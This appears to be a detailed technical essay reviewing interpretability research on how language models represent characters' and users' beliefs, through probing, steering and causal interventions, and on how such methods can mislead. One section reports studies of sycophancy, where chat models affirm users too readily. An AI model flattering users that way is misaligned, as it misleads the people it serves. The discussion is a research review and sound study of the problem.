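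Across the four versions, a model that always names the real place, the first place mentioned or the last place mentioned is right exactly half the time. But the real place is always the last one mentioned, so a probe that seems to track where the keys are might only track which place came last. Writing "to the basket from the drawer" in some stories fixes this, because the real place is then no longer mentioned last.

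The other shortcut is to name the first place if the story contains "not" and the last place otherwise. This rule gets all four versions right without using what Lena could see. It fails on stories that contain "not" even though Lena knows about the move, for example if she doesn't see the move but Omar tells her about it, or if she watches the move but doesn't see the cat come in.

### A barista and a pitcher of milk

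Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used stories of this kind from BigToM, a collection that GPT-4 wrote from a template. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers added a statement about what the pitcher contains and recorded activations at its last token in Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They trained separate linear probes to predict whether the statement is true and whether Noor would agree with it.

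| Noor sees the swap | Statement: the pitcher contains | True | Noor would agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | almond milk | yes | yes |
| yes | oat milk | no | no |
| no | almond milk | yes | no |
| no | oat milk | no | yes |

They probed the model's attention heads, which work in parallel within each attention step. The probe on the best head for the truth of the statement was 97.8% accurate, and the probe on the best head for the character's belief was 78.3% accurate. For most heads, accuracy on the character's belief was no better than chance.

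The 78.3% suggests that the best head probably carried some information about the character's belief itself, though not very reliably. Let o be 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and let s be 1 if Noor sees the swap and −1 if she doesn't. Noor agrees exactly when o × s = 1, the same pattern that made linear probes fail for black discs in Othello. A linear probe that could use only o and s would be right for at most three of their four combinations, or 75%, and to reach that it would have to get every statement right for one kind of story and only half of them right for the other. The best head's accuracy was much more even, at 81% when the character's belief was true and 76% when it was false. Probes with an extra layer did better overall, but they could have multiplied o by s themselves.

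Zhu and colleagues also trained probes to tell all four rows apart, and the best was right 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This is weaker evidence that the model represents belief, because each row has its own combination of o and s. A probe can identify the row from whether the statement is true and whether Noor saw the swap, without any information about what she believes.

### Steering towards the character's view

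Zhu and colleagues then steered the model by adding directions from the probes to the most accurate heads as it answered two-option questions, such as whether Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk or almond milk. They repeated the test on a second model, DeepSeek-7B-Chat.

| Model | Direction added | True-belief stories | False-belief stories | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | none | 95% | 33% | 31% |
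| Mistral | random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral | character agrees | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Mistral | statement is false | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Mistral | character agrees and statement is false | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek | none | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek | random | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| DeepSeek | character agrees and statement is false | 63% | 74% | 38% |

The direction for the character's agreement, which should be the closest to belief, had almost no effect. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model's stronger representation of the facts outweighed it. The direction from the four-way probe worked best. Pushing Mistral away from the truth produced, by itself, about half of its improvement on false-belief stories.

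With only two options, a model can answer any false-belief question correctly by choosing the one that doesn't match the facts. Mistral also got both versions of a story right more often, so it must still have distinguished between them. But it may already have had the information about what the character saw and favoured the factual answer too strongly, in which case a constant push away from that answer would be enough to explain the improvement. DeepSeek got both versions right about as often as before, and slightly less often than with a random direction.

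Some of the improvement had nothing to do with belief. Steering corrected 33 of Mistral's 100 answers about false beliefs, but in at least three of these the unsteered model had written the right belief after the wrong letter. For example, it answered "b) Juan believes the tomatoes are ripe and perfect" when that was option a.

The steering direction also transferred to other tasks. When Mistral had to predict what a character would do next, its accuracy on false-belief stories rose from 30% to 40%. When it had to infer the belief from what the character did, its accuracy rose from 22% to 38% on false-belief stories but fell from 91% to 73% on true-belief stories. On ToMi, an older collection with quite different wording, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 64% to 71%. Scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, hardly changed.

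The direction therefore isn't specific to one question format and doesn't damage the model in general. However, a direction that only made the model avoid the facts would also help with false-belief questions in all of these tasks, so the transfer doesn't show that the direction represents belief.

### Size, fine-tuning and changes to the prompt

*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) extended the probing to 12 Llama-2 and Pythia models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. It used the same stories but probed the residual stream. Even in the smallest model, a probe for the truth of the statement was 95% accurate. Probes for the character's belief generally did better in larger models, reaching about 80% in Llama-2-13B but only about 60% in Pythia-12B. The paper attributes this gap to training data, since Llama-2 was trained on nearly seven times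 as much text.

Fine-tuning is the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It raised the probe's accuracy on the character's belief by up to 29 percentage points in Llama-2-7B and 26 in Pythia-6.9B, but had little effect in the 70-billion-parameter model. One possible reason for the gains is that fine-tuning teaches a model to evaluate a statement when it reaches the end, where the probe reads the activations.

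Bortoletto and colleagues also changed the prompt in four ways that left the character's belief the same:

- They added ten random tokens to the statement.
- They added a second statement taken from another story.
- They specified that the statement was about the end of the story.
- They spelled out what the character believed at the start.

Stating the initial belief was the only change that improved the probes for the character's belief. The other changes generally made them worse, even the note about the end of the story, which should have removed an ambiguity. Probes for the truth of the statement stayed at around 95% or higher. So these models represented the facts robustly, but their representations of the character's belief, or at least the parts a linear probe could find, depended on irrelevant details.

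In one of two controls for memorization, the researchers shuffled the training labels at random, and the probes' accuracy fell to chance. But shuffled labels have no pattern that generalizes to new stories, so a probe would score at chance there however much it had memorized. Hewitt and Liang's control task avoided this problem by using consistent random tags.

In the other, more useful control, Bortoletto and colleagues compressed the activations to between 2 and 1,000 numbers before training the probes, which gave the probes much less room to memorize. The Llama-2 probes generally kept most of their accuracy with far fewer numbers than the full activations contain.

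These controls support the claim that the differences between models are real and don't come from larger models giving the probes more numbers to memorize with. They don't justify Bortoletto and colleagues' conclusion that the probes capture structured beliefs rather than spurious correlations, because a cue that runs through all the stories would survive both controls.

Bortoletto and colleagues also steered the models without using probes. They averaged the difference between a model's activations on correct and incorrect answers to the belief questions, then added the resulting vector to its activations while it answered new questions. This raised the share of stories that Llama-2-13B-chat got right in both versions from 47% to 91%. The same vector raised the share from 31% to 87% when the model had to infer a belief from an action.

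These gains are much larger than Zhu and colleagues', and the researchers interpret the vector as a direction for taking another person's perspective. But the vector was built from correct and incorrect answers, so it may also represent correctness in general. That would explain why it also improved answers in control stories, where the event, such as a musician starting to play while Noor makes coffee, changes nothing that matters to the character.

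### Locating units with outdated photographs

Neuroscientists look for brain regions involved in theory of mind by scanning people while they read two kinds of story. In one, a character has a false belief, and in the other, a photograph shows something that has since changed. Both require the reader to keep track of outdated information, but only the false-belief story involves a mind.

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, applied this method to language models to find out whether they use the same units for theory of mind and pragmatics. Pragmatics means working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words, as with irony or a hint. Across 48 models, accuracy on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.68. Theory of mind accuracy also predicted pragmatics accuracy better than scores on grammar and logical inference did, which makes general language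 skill a less likely explanation for the correlation.

To locate the units, the researchers had GPT-5 write 1,400 short items based on materials from brain-imaging research. In one, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia puts them in a drawer while he is out. In a matching control item, a printed bus schedule is out of date. Other items describe a game in which players divide money. The same story comes with a question about either what a player believes or how much money the player ends up with, so the story's wording can't distinguish the two conditions.

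A unit here is one number in the output of one layer. In each of 20 models, Tsvilodub and colleagues selected the units whose values differed most reliably between target and control items, up to 1% of all units. They set these units to zero and retested the model on 19 to 24 sets of questions about theory of mind and pragmatics. For comparison, they also zeroed the same number of units that responded least to the contrast.

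| Kind of question | Drop after zeroing the located units | How much larger than the drop for the comparison units |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) |
| Pragmatics | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.39) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) |

The drops are in log-odds, with 95% intervals in brackets. For a model that is right about half the time, 0.25 log-odds is about 6 percentage points and 0.06 is about 1.5. Roughly three quarters of the drop also occurred when the researchers zeroed units that did not respond to the contrast. The located units matter more for both kinds of task, but the difference is small.

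Results also differed widely between the sets of items included in the average. Units located with the game items mattered much more than the comparison units, with differences of 0.49 for theory of mind and 0.50 for pragmatics, but zeroing them also lowered scores on grammar and logical inference. The false-belief items gave differences of 0.27 and 0.22 without a clear effect on general language ability, and are probably the best evidence for shared units. Irony and deception items should be closest to pragmatics, but the units located with them mattered no more for pragmatics than the comparison units. Tsvilodub and colleagues call this result puzzling.

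Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested 13 of the models on entity tracking, which means following what is in each of several boxes. For most sets of items, including the false-belief and game items, zeroing the located units damaged entity tracking more than any other ability tested. Tracking boxes doesn't require estimating anyone's mental state, so the located units may mainly keep track of what is where, which would help with both false-belief stories and some conversations. They call their evidence for shared mechanisms suggestive, which seems right. The evidence that those mechanisms are social is weaker.

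More recent research fits this interpretation. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and to a lesser extent Gemma-2-27B-it, on matched sets of prompts. It found a group of attention heads in the middle layers that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, and another group in later layers that retrieves the answer. The paper also tested false photographs and tasks that involve neither situations nor natural language, and concludes that general mechanisms contribute substantially to performance on false-belief tasks. It leaves open whether models also have mechanisms specific to belief.

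If a model uses the same heads for beliefs and photographs, contrasting the two cancels out much of the mechanism that solves the task. The remaining units might respond to another difference between the stories, such as the presence of people. The contrast is useful for finding mechanisms specific to reasoning about minds, but it can miss others that the model uses to predict where Tom will look for his keys.

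A model could still represent Tom's belief using general mechanisms, just as people use general memory to remember what their friends know. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports that a belief about someone else's belief uses the same slot as a simple belief. Its stories rule out answers based on recency, copying or the standard template.

### What a user believes in a long conversation

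Chat assistants have to deal with users' beliefs, which are seldom presented as a tidy story. *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (Kamdar, 2025) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 1,452 conversations about 121 claims, such as "the Great Wall is visible from space". In each conversation, GPT-5-mini played a user who believed the claim, rejected it or was unsure, but did not say so outright. The conversation then went off topic for three to six turns before returning to the claim with a neutral question.

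At the end of that question, a probe identified the user's belief 81.7% of the time for claims it had not seen in training, compared with 57.9% for a baseline that used only word counts. This baseline is probably too low, because word counts from the first message alone were 86.4% accurate, and the model can still attend to that message later. The probe therefore doesn't clearly beat the best available cue in the text.

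Kamdar then blocked attention from the last token to the first message and retrained the probes. Their accuracy on the user's belief fell to about 38–40%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, while probes for whether the claim is true stayed above 80%. The model therefore seems to look up the information in the first message when needed, like the lookback mechanism other researchers found in false-belief stories. It may be retrieving an estimate of the user's belief or just the wording that suggests that belief.

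Steering had no reliable effect on the model's answers. The directions for different claims were also almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.15, so the probing result falls well short of Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity standard. Kamdar used a small model and had trouble getting some interventions to work, so a larger model might give a clearer result.

### Videos, and the trouble with tidy stories

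*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapted the false-belief test to video. Its dataset, GridToM, has 1,296 short clips with text descriptions, in which two characters move around a map with three rooms. A character in a room can see what happens outside only when the door is open. Linear probes on attention heads in the open model LLaVA-Next-Video separated correct from incorrect belief statements.

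Steering along the probes' directions raised the share of stories where LLaVA-Next-Video answered both versions correctly from 0.8% to 22.0%, which is still below the 25% expected from picking each answer at random. Qwen2-VL improved from 23.6% to 31.2%. The steering clearly affects the answers, but these results don't show that either model reasons well about beliefs.

On GridToM, GPT-4o, given both video and text, answered 100% of false-belief questions correctly but only 6.2% of true-belief questions. Llama-3.3-70B, given text alone, scored 100% and 0%. People given both video and text scored 99.9% on both kinds of question. Li, Liu and colleagues suggest that the models had learned the pattern of false-belief tests so well that they applied it even to true-belief stories, where the door was open. Mistral made the opposite mistake on BigToM, usually answering with the real state of the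 world.

This supports a common objection to research with false-belief stories, that the stories resemble published test items. A model may have learned that when one person puts an object down and another moves it, the answer is the first place. Even a newly written story with the same plot can trigger this rule. Using a probe doesn't avoid the problem, because the model might compute the rule's answer internally, and the probe would then detect that answer. The rule would be a bad guide to most of what people do in ordinary text, where their beliefs are more often true.

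Newer models may do better on the open-door stories, and Doubao-1.5-Pro, one of the models in the GridToM study, already answered every simple belief question correctly with text alone. But we can't tell from perfect answers to one question what else a model represents. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice moves a ball from a box to a basket after Bob leaves. A model correctly answers that Bob will look in the box, but gets wrong what Bob thinks Alice believes. Bob didn't see the move, so he should assume that Alice also believes the ball is in the box.

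Bawatneh and colleagues therefore had models list the beliefs of every character in 895 stories. The best model's F1 score was only about 62%, and performance dropped when models had to assign the facts of the story to particular characters. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced the reference answers. The researchers had selected it using just 21 stories with human labels, so some apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements. The written lists may also leave out beliefs that a model represents internally.

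### Rules for writing test stories

1. Write every story in all four versions, and keep the versions together when dividing the data into training and test sets.
2. Let the plot determine the belief without stating it. In one BigToM story, Juan buys tomatoes "which he believes are ripe and perfect", and in another a baker "unknowingly" picks up flour instead of powdered sugar. A probe could learn to rely on either phrase.
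3. Vary how characters find things out. Lena might see the move in a mirror, hear the basket creak or get a text message from Omar. In other stories, she should miss something that has nothing to do with the keys.
4. Add a third place, such as the coat pocket where Lena kept her keys yesterday. A model that only avoids the real place then has two places left to choose from.
5. Vary the order of the places, so that the last one mentioned is sometimes where the keys are, sometimes where Lena believes they are, and sometimes neither.
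6. Write a matching story without a mind, for example about a photograph of the kitchen from before Omar moved the keys. If a probe for Lena's belief works equally well on the photograph, it may be detecting outdated information in general.
7. Put the same plot into text that doesn't look like a test, such as an email from a colleague who missed the message about a meeting changing rooms.
8. Ask several questions about each story, including where Lena will look, what she would tell a visitor, and whether an empty drawer would surprise her.
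9. Give credit only when the model gets all four versions right. With two options, random guessing succeeds on one set in 16, and always naming the real place never succeeds.
10. Compare the probe with a text classifier that can combine cues, such as the word "not" and the order of the places. A classifier that only adds up word counts can't learn the two-cue rule, so beating it doesn't rule that shortcut out.

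## Changing the activations to see whether the model uses the representation

A probe for Lena's belief might get every version of every story right even if the model never uses the information that the probe reads. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a network with just three hidden units in which this can happen. Take an input x and let

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, output = 2h₂ + h₃

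A probe can read x perfectly from h₁, but h₁ has no effect on the output, so setting it to zero changes nothing. Setting h₃ to zero makes the output zero. A language model could similarly carry information about a user's mood that its later layers don't use. To find out whether they use it, researchers have to change the activations and see how the output changes.

### Removing, steering and swapping

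Researchers mainly use three kinds of intervention. With h for the activations on a text, v for a direction and h′ for the activations on another text, they are:

- Removal: h − (h · v / v · v) v
- Steering: h + αv, where the researcher chooses the strength α
- Interchange: h + ((h′ · v − h · v) / v · v) v

The fear direction from the first section, (0.5, −1, 2), gave the break-in message a score of 3 and the dentist message −1. The interventions change those scores as follows.

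| Intervention | Break-in | Dentist | What a fitting change in the output would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | −1 | |
| Removal | 0 | 0 | The output depends on information along this direction |
| Steering with α = 1 | 8.25 | 4.25 | A push along this direction is enough to change the output |
| Interchange | −1 | 3 | The difference between the two texts along this direction helps produce the difference in their outputs |

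Removal is the most direct test of whether the model needs the information, but a score of zero doesn't always mean "unknown". With the earlier threshold of 1, for example, zero counts as calm. Setting the score to its average over many texts avoids some of this problem. Removal can also leave the reply unchanged because the model has a second copy of the information elsewhere, so an unchanged reply is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the fear information.

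Steering can push the activations further than any text would. If no real message scores 8.25, the reply at that score is weak evidence of how the model treats frightened people. An interchange intervention uses scores that real texts produced, and it lets the researcher predict a particular answer. Researchers often swap the whole vector at a token, without needing to identify a direction.

Interchange interventions are also the basis of causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through some part of the network. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which runs the model on two inputs, then runs it on the first again while holding one component at its value from the second. The resulting change in output is the indirect effect through that component. Suppose a model suggests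 a $120 hotel to a user who mentions a bus pass and a $200 hotel to one who mentions a yacht. If inserting the model's representation of the second user's wealth into the first conversation raises the suggestion to $180, the indirect effect is $60 of the $80 total effect. The other $20 may come directly from the word "yacht".

### Controls for steering

Any large enough change to the activations can disrupt a model, so researchers compare their vector with random vectors of the same length. This control is necessary but weak, because a random vector barely changes the activations along the directions the model uses. In a model with 4,096 numbers per token, a random vector's cosine similarity with any given direction is typically only about 1/64.

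Steering with vectors for other variables is a harder test. If a fear vector makes the dentist's assistant more reassuring, an anger vector built from the same kinds of text and scaled to the same length should have a different effect. Steering is not always this specific, and in Holmov and colleagues' experiments it often changed the model's answers about attributes they had not targeted.

Researchers should also test a range of strengths in both directions. The effect should grow with α and reverse when α is negative, at least until the change is too large for the model to write sensibly. To detect that point, they need a measure of general performance, such as accuracy on an unrelated exam or a rating of overall quality. Without one, they can't tell whether a model has stopped flattering users only because it has stopped writing useful replies.

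### The lookback mechanism

The most detailed account of how a model answers questions about belief comes from interchange interventions. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave a model simple stories and asked it what one of the characters believes a container holds. In one story, for example, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The prompt states that the correct answer is "unknown" if the character neither filled the container nor saw the other character fill it.

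Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered 95% of these questions correctly for stories without sentences about who could see whom, and 92% for stories with them. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 72% and 31% correctly. For each swap, the researchers used 80 pairs of stories whose questions the model had answered correctly.

They propose that the model tags each character, object and drink with an ordering ID, which records whether it was the first or second of its kind to appear. Bob, the bottle and the beer would have "first" tags, and Carla, the cup and the coffee would have "second" tags, regardless of which words are used.

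In a lookback, the model makes two copies of a tag and stores one with some information in the story and the other at a later token. Attention then matches the copies and retrieves the information. This suits a model that processes the story before the question, because it doesn't have to prepare an answer to every possible question.

Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the steps are roughly these:

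1. In layers 20–34, the tokens for the characters and objects carry their tags.
2. In layers 33–38, the token "coffee" holds copies of Carla's tag and the cup's tag, alongside its own tag as the second drink.
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, and copies of their tags reach the final token by about layer 34. They match the copies at "coffee", and the model fetches the tag "second drink". Prakash and colleagues call this the binding lookback.
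4. The final token holds that tag until about layer 52. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses it to find the second drink and fetches the word "coffee". This is the answer lookback.

The evidence for the tags comes from a second story that reverses the order and changes the drinks. Carla fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with something else. The question is the same, but the answer is now the first drink, "tea". The researchers copied the final token's activations from this story into the original one, and also swapped activations at other tokens.

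| What they copied into the original story | Layers | Answer | What the hypothesis says happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token, from the tea story | After 56 | coffee → tea | The token already holds the word |
| Final token, from the tea story | 34–52 | coffee → beer | The token holds the tag "first drink" |
| Both drink tokens, from a story with the same drinks in reverse order | 33–38 | coffee → beer | The drinks keep their words but exchange tags |
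| Character and object tokens, with the drink tokens held fixed | 20–34 | coffee → beer | The question's tags now match the other drink |
| Character and object tokens, with the drink tokens free to change | All | Mostly unchanged | Both copies of each tag change together, so they still match |

The answer "beer" in the second row is the most striking result. Beer was the wrong answer in the original story, and the tea story doesn't mention it, so the copied activations can't have carried the word "beer" or a preference for it. They must have carried something that picks out beer when the model applies it to the original story, such as "first drink". The model answered "beer" consistently across layers 34–52, and "tea" in all 80 cases after layer 56. The last row also supports the hypothesis, which correctly predicted that a large edit would do very little.

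If the story says that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model's answer about Bob's belief changes from "unknown" to "coffee". Copying the activations at that sentence into a story where Bob can't see Carla produced the same change, but only in layers 10–23. Copying the activations at the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Between those ranges, only copying both sets of activations together worked. A third lookback, for visibility, would explain this gap, because changing only one copy of a tag leaves the two copies mismatched.

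Results from blocking attention between sentences suggest that this visibility lookback fetches the ordering ID of the character being watched, but the researchers describe this as speculation.

Swapping whole vectors gave the same pattern in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. When stories had three characters, all three models could answer if the story said nothing about visibility, but none could do so consistently if visibility was mentioned. Llama-3-70B-Instruct showed similar effects in similar layers on BigToM, the collection with Noor and the oat milk. However, the parts of the activations that held the tags were quite different in the two sets of stories. The model seems to use a similar procedure on both, but a direction found in one set might not work in the other. If it didn't, the representation would fall short of Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity standard.

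The mechanism is good evidence against simple word-matching, but much of it isn't specific to belief. In Prakash and colleagues' stories, a character either knows what a container holds or has no belief about it, so no character has a false belief. When a story has no visibility sentence, the model only has to work out who filled which container. The visibility lookback comes closest to computing a belief from what a character saw, but it is the least certain part of the mechanism. BigToM contains false beliefs, but Prakash and colleagues could repeat only some of their experiments on it, and they call that evidence preliminary.

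### User models and their effect on replies

A user's attributes are harder to test this way, because there is no exact list of correct replies. In *What Kind of User Are You?* (2025), Chen, Wu and colleagues followed up their dashboard study with a two-step causal mediation analysis. They first measured how information in a conversation changed a probe's estimate of the user, for instance by deleting one word at a time. Then they edited the activations along the probe's direction and measured how the reply changed.

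Across 120 user requests, the edits had the same effect as stating the user's attribute in the prompt. As the researchers gradually raised the represented socioeconomic status, the model suggested increasingly expensive items. They found that the user model causally affected the responses of every chatbot they tested.

The comparison with a stated attribute is a useful control, because a general direction for luxury would be less likely to reproduce the other effects of telling the model who the user is. But the two steps don't show that a cue affects the reply through the representation. Suppose a cue such as a bus pass lowers the probe's estimate by one unit, and the researchers lower it by ten. The reply may change a lot even if the cue normally affects the reply in some other way. To find out, researchers would need to hold the estimate fixed while the cue changes, then check how much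 of the cue's effect disappears.

Chen and colleagues call the analysis delicate because the cues are subtle and other variables vary with them. They dropped a non-binary gender category from their synthetic conversations because the generated text and the resulting probes did not separate it from sexual orientation. Probes trained on the remaining conversations predicted the self-reported gender of Reddit users with 89.5% accuracy, though word choice alone might also predict it well.

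Holmov and colleagues report that changing a model's estimate of the user's intent changed whether it refused the same request. But their directions for harmful intent and a hostile manner were very similar, so the edit may also have changed how rude the user seemed.

### Steering assumptions to reduce sycophancy

Chat models often affirm users too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this happens partly because models overestimate how often users want reassurance. The researchers asked models to score each message from 0 to 1 on nine assumptions, such as whether the user is seeking emotional support, is seeking objectivity, or is right.

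The researchers then trained linear probes to predict these scores from Llama 70B's and Llama 8B's activations, averaged over a message. On average, the probes explained 64% of the variance in the scores for Llama 70B and 50% for Llama 8B. When the researchers added a sentence telling the model to assume, or not to assume, that the user wanted a certain kind of response, nearly all the probes' scores moved in the expected direction.

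For steering, they added the probes' directions at nine strengths from −4 to 4, and another model rated the replies for three kinds of sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 5:

- Emotional validation rose when they strengthened assumptions such as emotional support seeking, and fell when they strengthened the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help.
- Vague, indirect advice also rose with the first group of assumptions, but the second group had no significant effect on it.
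- Acceptance of a user's questionable premises fell when they strengthened the second group, though only slightly.

Most of the significant rank correlations between strength and sycophancy had absolute values above 0.79. A high correlation across the nine strengths means that the ratings changed in a consistent direction, but the change can still be small, as it was for questionable premises.

Contrary to the researchers' hypothesis, strengthening the assumption that the user wanted objectivity made the replies more indirect. This may be because a more objective reply contains fewer opinions and so sounds less direct. A probe's name is therefore not a reliable guide to how changing the activations along its direction will affect the replies.

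Cheng and colleagues checked whether steering made the replies worse overall by scoring them with a separate model trained to rate quality. At steering strengths from −4 to 4, the rating never fell by more than about 10%, but it fell significantly at much larger strengths such as 8. They also steered with probes trained directly on sycophancy. This reduced sycophancy by about as much as steering with the assumption probes, but it lowered the quality rating by more than half in the worst case. They take the difference as a sign that assumptions are a mediating factor in sycophancy.

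That conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports. Steering an assumption may do less damage for many reasons. The researchers warn that there may be "an unidentified latent causal mediator", or that the directions may capture linguistic features that go with the assumptions. For instance, the emotional support direction might represent an emotional topic or a comforting style. Many of the labels also came from Gemini rather than Llama, so a probe could predict Gemini's score from Llama's activations. Such a probe may track what any reader would infer from the message rather than what Llama assumes.

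Researchers could run a mediation test with two versions of a message, one of which gets a more sycophantic reply from the model. They would hold the model's activations along the assumption's direction at the same value for both. If the difference in sycophancy remained, the assumption could not be its main cause.

### A vector may favor the answer that was already likelier

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) raise a more general objection in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*. They define an answer's "basin" as all the continuations that lead to that answer, and the basin's mass as the total probability of those continuations, which is how likely the model already is to give the answer. They argue that many directions researchers name after correctness, bias or safety really track this mass.

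Suppose a model has a 60% chance of comforting a user and a 40% chance of criticizing them. A vector that only strengthens the model's existing preference might multiply the log-odds by 1.5, which raises the chance of comfort to about 65%. If the chance of comfort starts at 40%, the same vector lowers it to about 35%. A researcher who tested only the first case could mistakenly conclude that the vector represents a need for reassurance.

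Yu and colleagues found this reversal in Gemma-3-4B. They averaged the difference between its activations on correct and wrong answers, then added the resulting vector while the model answered questions about social bias and safety. Adding the vector pushed the model toward whichever answer was already more probable, even when that answer was wrong.

Their probe results support the same conclusion. They trained some probes only on pairs of wrong answers, labeled by which one the model gave a higher probability. In Qwen2.5-7B, these probes chose the correct answer to 78% of new science questions, compared with 50% for a baseline that used the average log-probability of each answer's tokens. The training data contained no correct answers, so the probes must have learned something that correlates with correctness.

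The steering evidence covers one model and two sets of fixed-option questions, and Yu and colleagues say that open-ended answers need better methods. But any steering study could include a simple test of the objection, using cases where the concept predicts the answer to which the model assigns a lower probability before steering. For sycophancy, these would be messages to which the unsteered model usually replies critically.

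Some earlier results already pass this test. Zhu and colleagues' steering moved Mistral away from answers it had initially rated most likely, which a vector that only made those answers more likely could not do. The lookback swaps are even stronger evidence, since "beer" was neither the most likely answer in the original story nor an answer that the copied activations could have favored.

### Dormant pathways

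An intervention can also produce the right answer through a part of the network that normally does nothing. In the three-unit network, take an original input of 1 and another input of 5. The hidden units are (1, 0, 1) for the first and (5, 0, 5) for the second. Now swap along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The original units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is

2 × 2 + 1 = 5

This is exactly what the second input would give, so the swap looks perfect even though h₃, which normally determines the output, still holds 1. The swap worked by moving information from the disconnected unit h₁ into the dormant unit h₂.

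*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* proposes removing the disconnected part of the direction and repeating the swap as a check. Here only h₂ is left, and it is 0 for both inputs, so the swap no longer has any effect. If the original effect had come from a direction that the network uses, it would have survived the removal.

Researchers disagree about how often this happens in real models. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range, and constructed examples in which this activates hidden pathways. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted pathways in four language models to measure the risk. The pathways were inactive on all the ordinary test prompts, so the models' behavior on those prompts didn't change.

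Liu and Chen then trained directions so that swapping activations along them would produce the desired answer, a method known as distributed alignment search. One task was to continue a sentence such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". On this task, 81% to 100% of the successful swaps relied mainly on a planted pathway when it pushed neurons outside their usual range. For singular and plural verbs in GPT-2, where the natural signal was strong, at most about 7% did. Training therefore tends to find a hidden shortcut when the shortcut is easier to use than the model's own mechanism.

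To detect such shortcuts, they limited each later neuron to the range it normally has when the model gives the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful ordinary interventions depended heavily on unusual neuron values. The one exception was in Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of a trained direction's successes with verbs looked suspicious when the researchers barred it from the most obvious places to find the signal.

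This is fairly reassuring about ordinary swaps on simple tasks. However, while the check caught 80% to 94% of the cases where planted pathways drove single neurons out of range, it caught only 2.6% at most when every neuron stayed within its range and just the combination was unusual. It also examined neurons only at the final token and could miss pathways that run through attention, as the lookbacks do. Later layers can also compensate for the limits, which distorts the estimate.

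A learned direction that has a larger effect than the whole vector is another warning sign. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives an example from a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, completing movie reviews. Swapping the last vector before the output changed the model's preference for "terrible" over "great" by exactly as much as changing the whole review. Swapping along a single learned direction in that vector changed it three times as much.

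Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of a vector's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole vector. If the whole vector has an effect of 1 and the learned direction has an effect of 3, the rest must have an effect of about −2. The learned direction has a larger effect because the usual training method rewards ever larger effects and so selects a direction without the parts that would reduce them, not because the direction represents the concept more purely. When they instead trained the direction to match the full effect of the input, most of the excess effect disappeared.

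They recommend comparing every learned swap with a swap of the whole vector at the same place. This comparison would not expose the dormant unit in the three-unit network, because both swaps change the output by 4, so it supplements the other checks rather than replacing them. In the answer lookback, Prakash and colleagues found the same changes whether they swapped whole vectors or only the learned parts.

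### Mappings that fit any algorithm

To swap only one variable, such as "first drink", a researcher needs a map from activations to variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, almost any algorithm will fit any network that solves the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer preserves all the information in the input and can produce every possible output.

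They also trained such maps on Pythia language models. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the hypothesized algorithm tracked the order of the names. With a flexible map, swaps gave the predicted answer 100% of the time even in networks with random weights, which can't do the task.

This is possible because even a random network has different activations for different texts. A flexible map can in effect identify the text from its activations, compute the answer itself, and then set the activations to values that produce that answer. The same worry arose for nonlinear probes in Othello. Many researchers had hoped interventions would settle it, but it applies to interventions too.

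Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) reply in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that not every mapping should count, and that generalization and prediction are the best way to decide which ones should. Sutter and colleagues agree that the map in their proof is an extreme case of overfitting, with no guarantee that it works on new inputs. When they restricted the maps to linear ones, the fit became nearly perfect only in the fully trained model.

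Restricting the map to linear functions helps but isn't always enough. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps also find features that imitate the hypothesized variable, for example by letting the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb is singular or plural. Testing the map on randomly held-out examples isn't enough either, since Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps passed that test.

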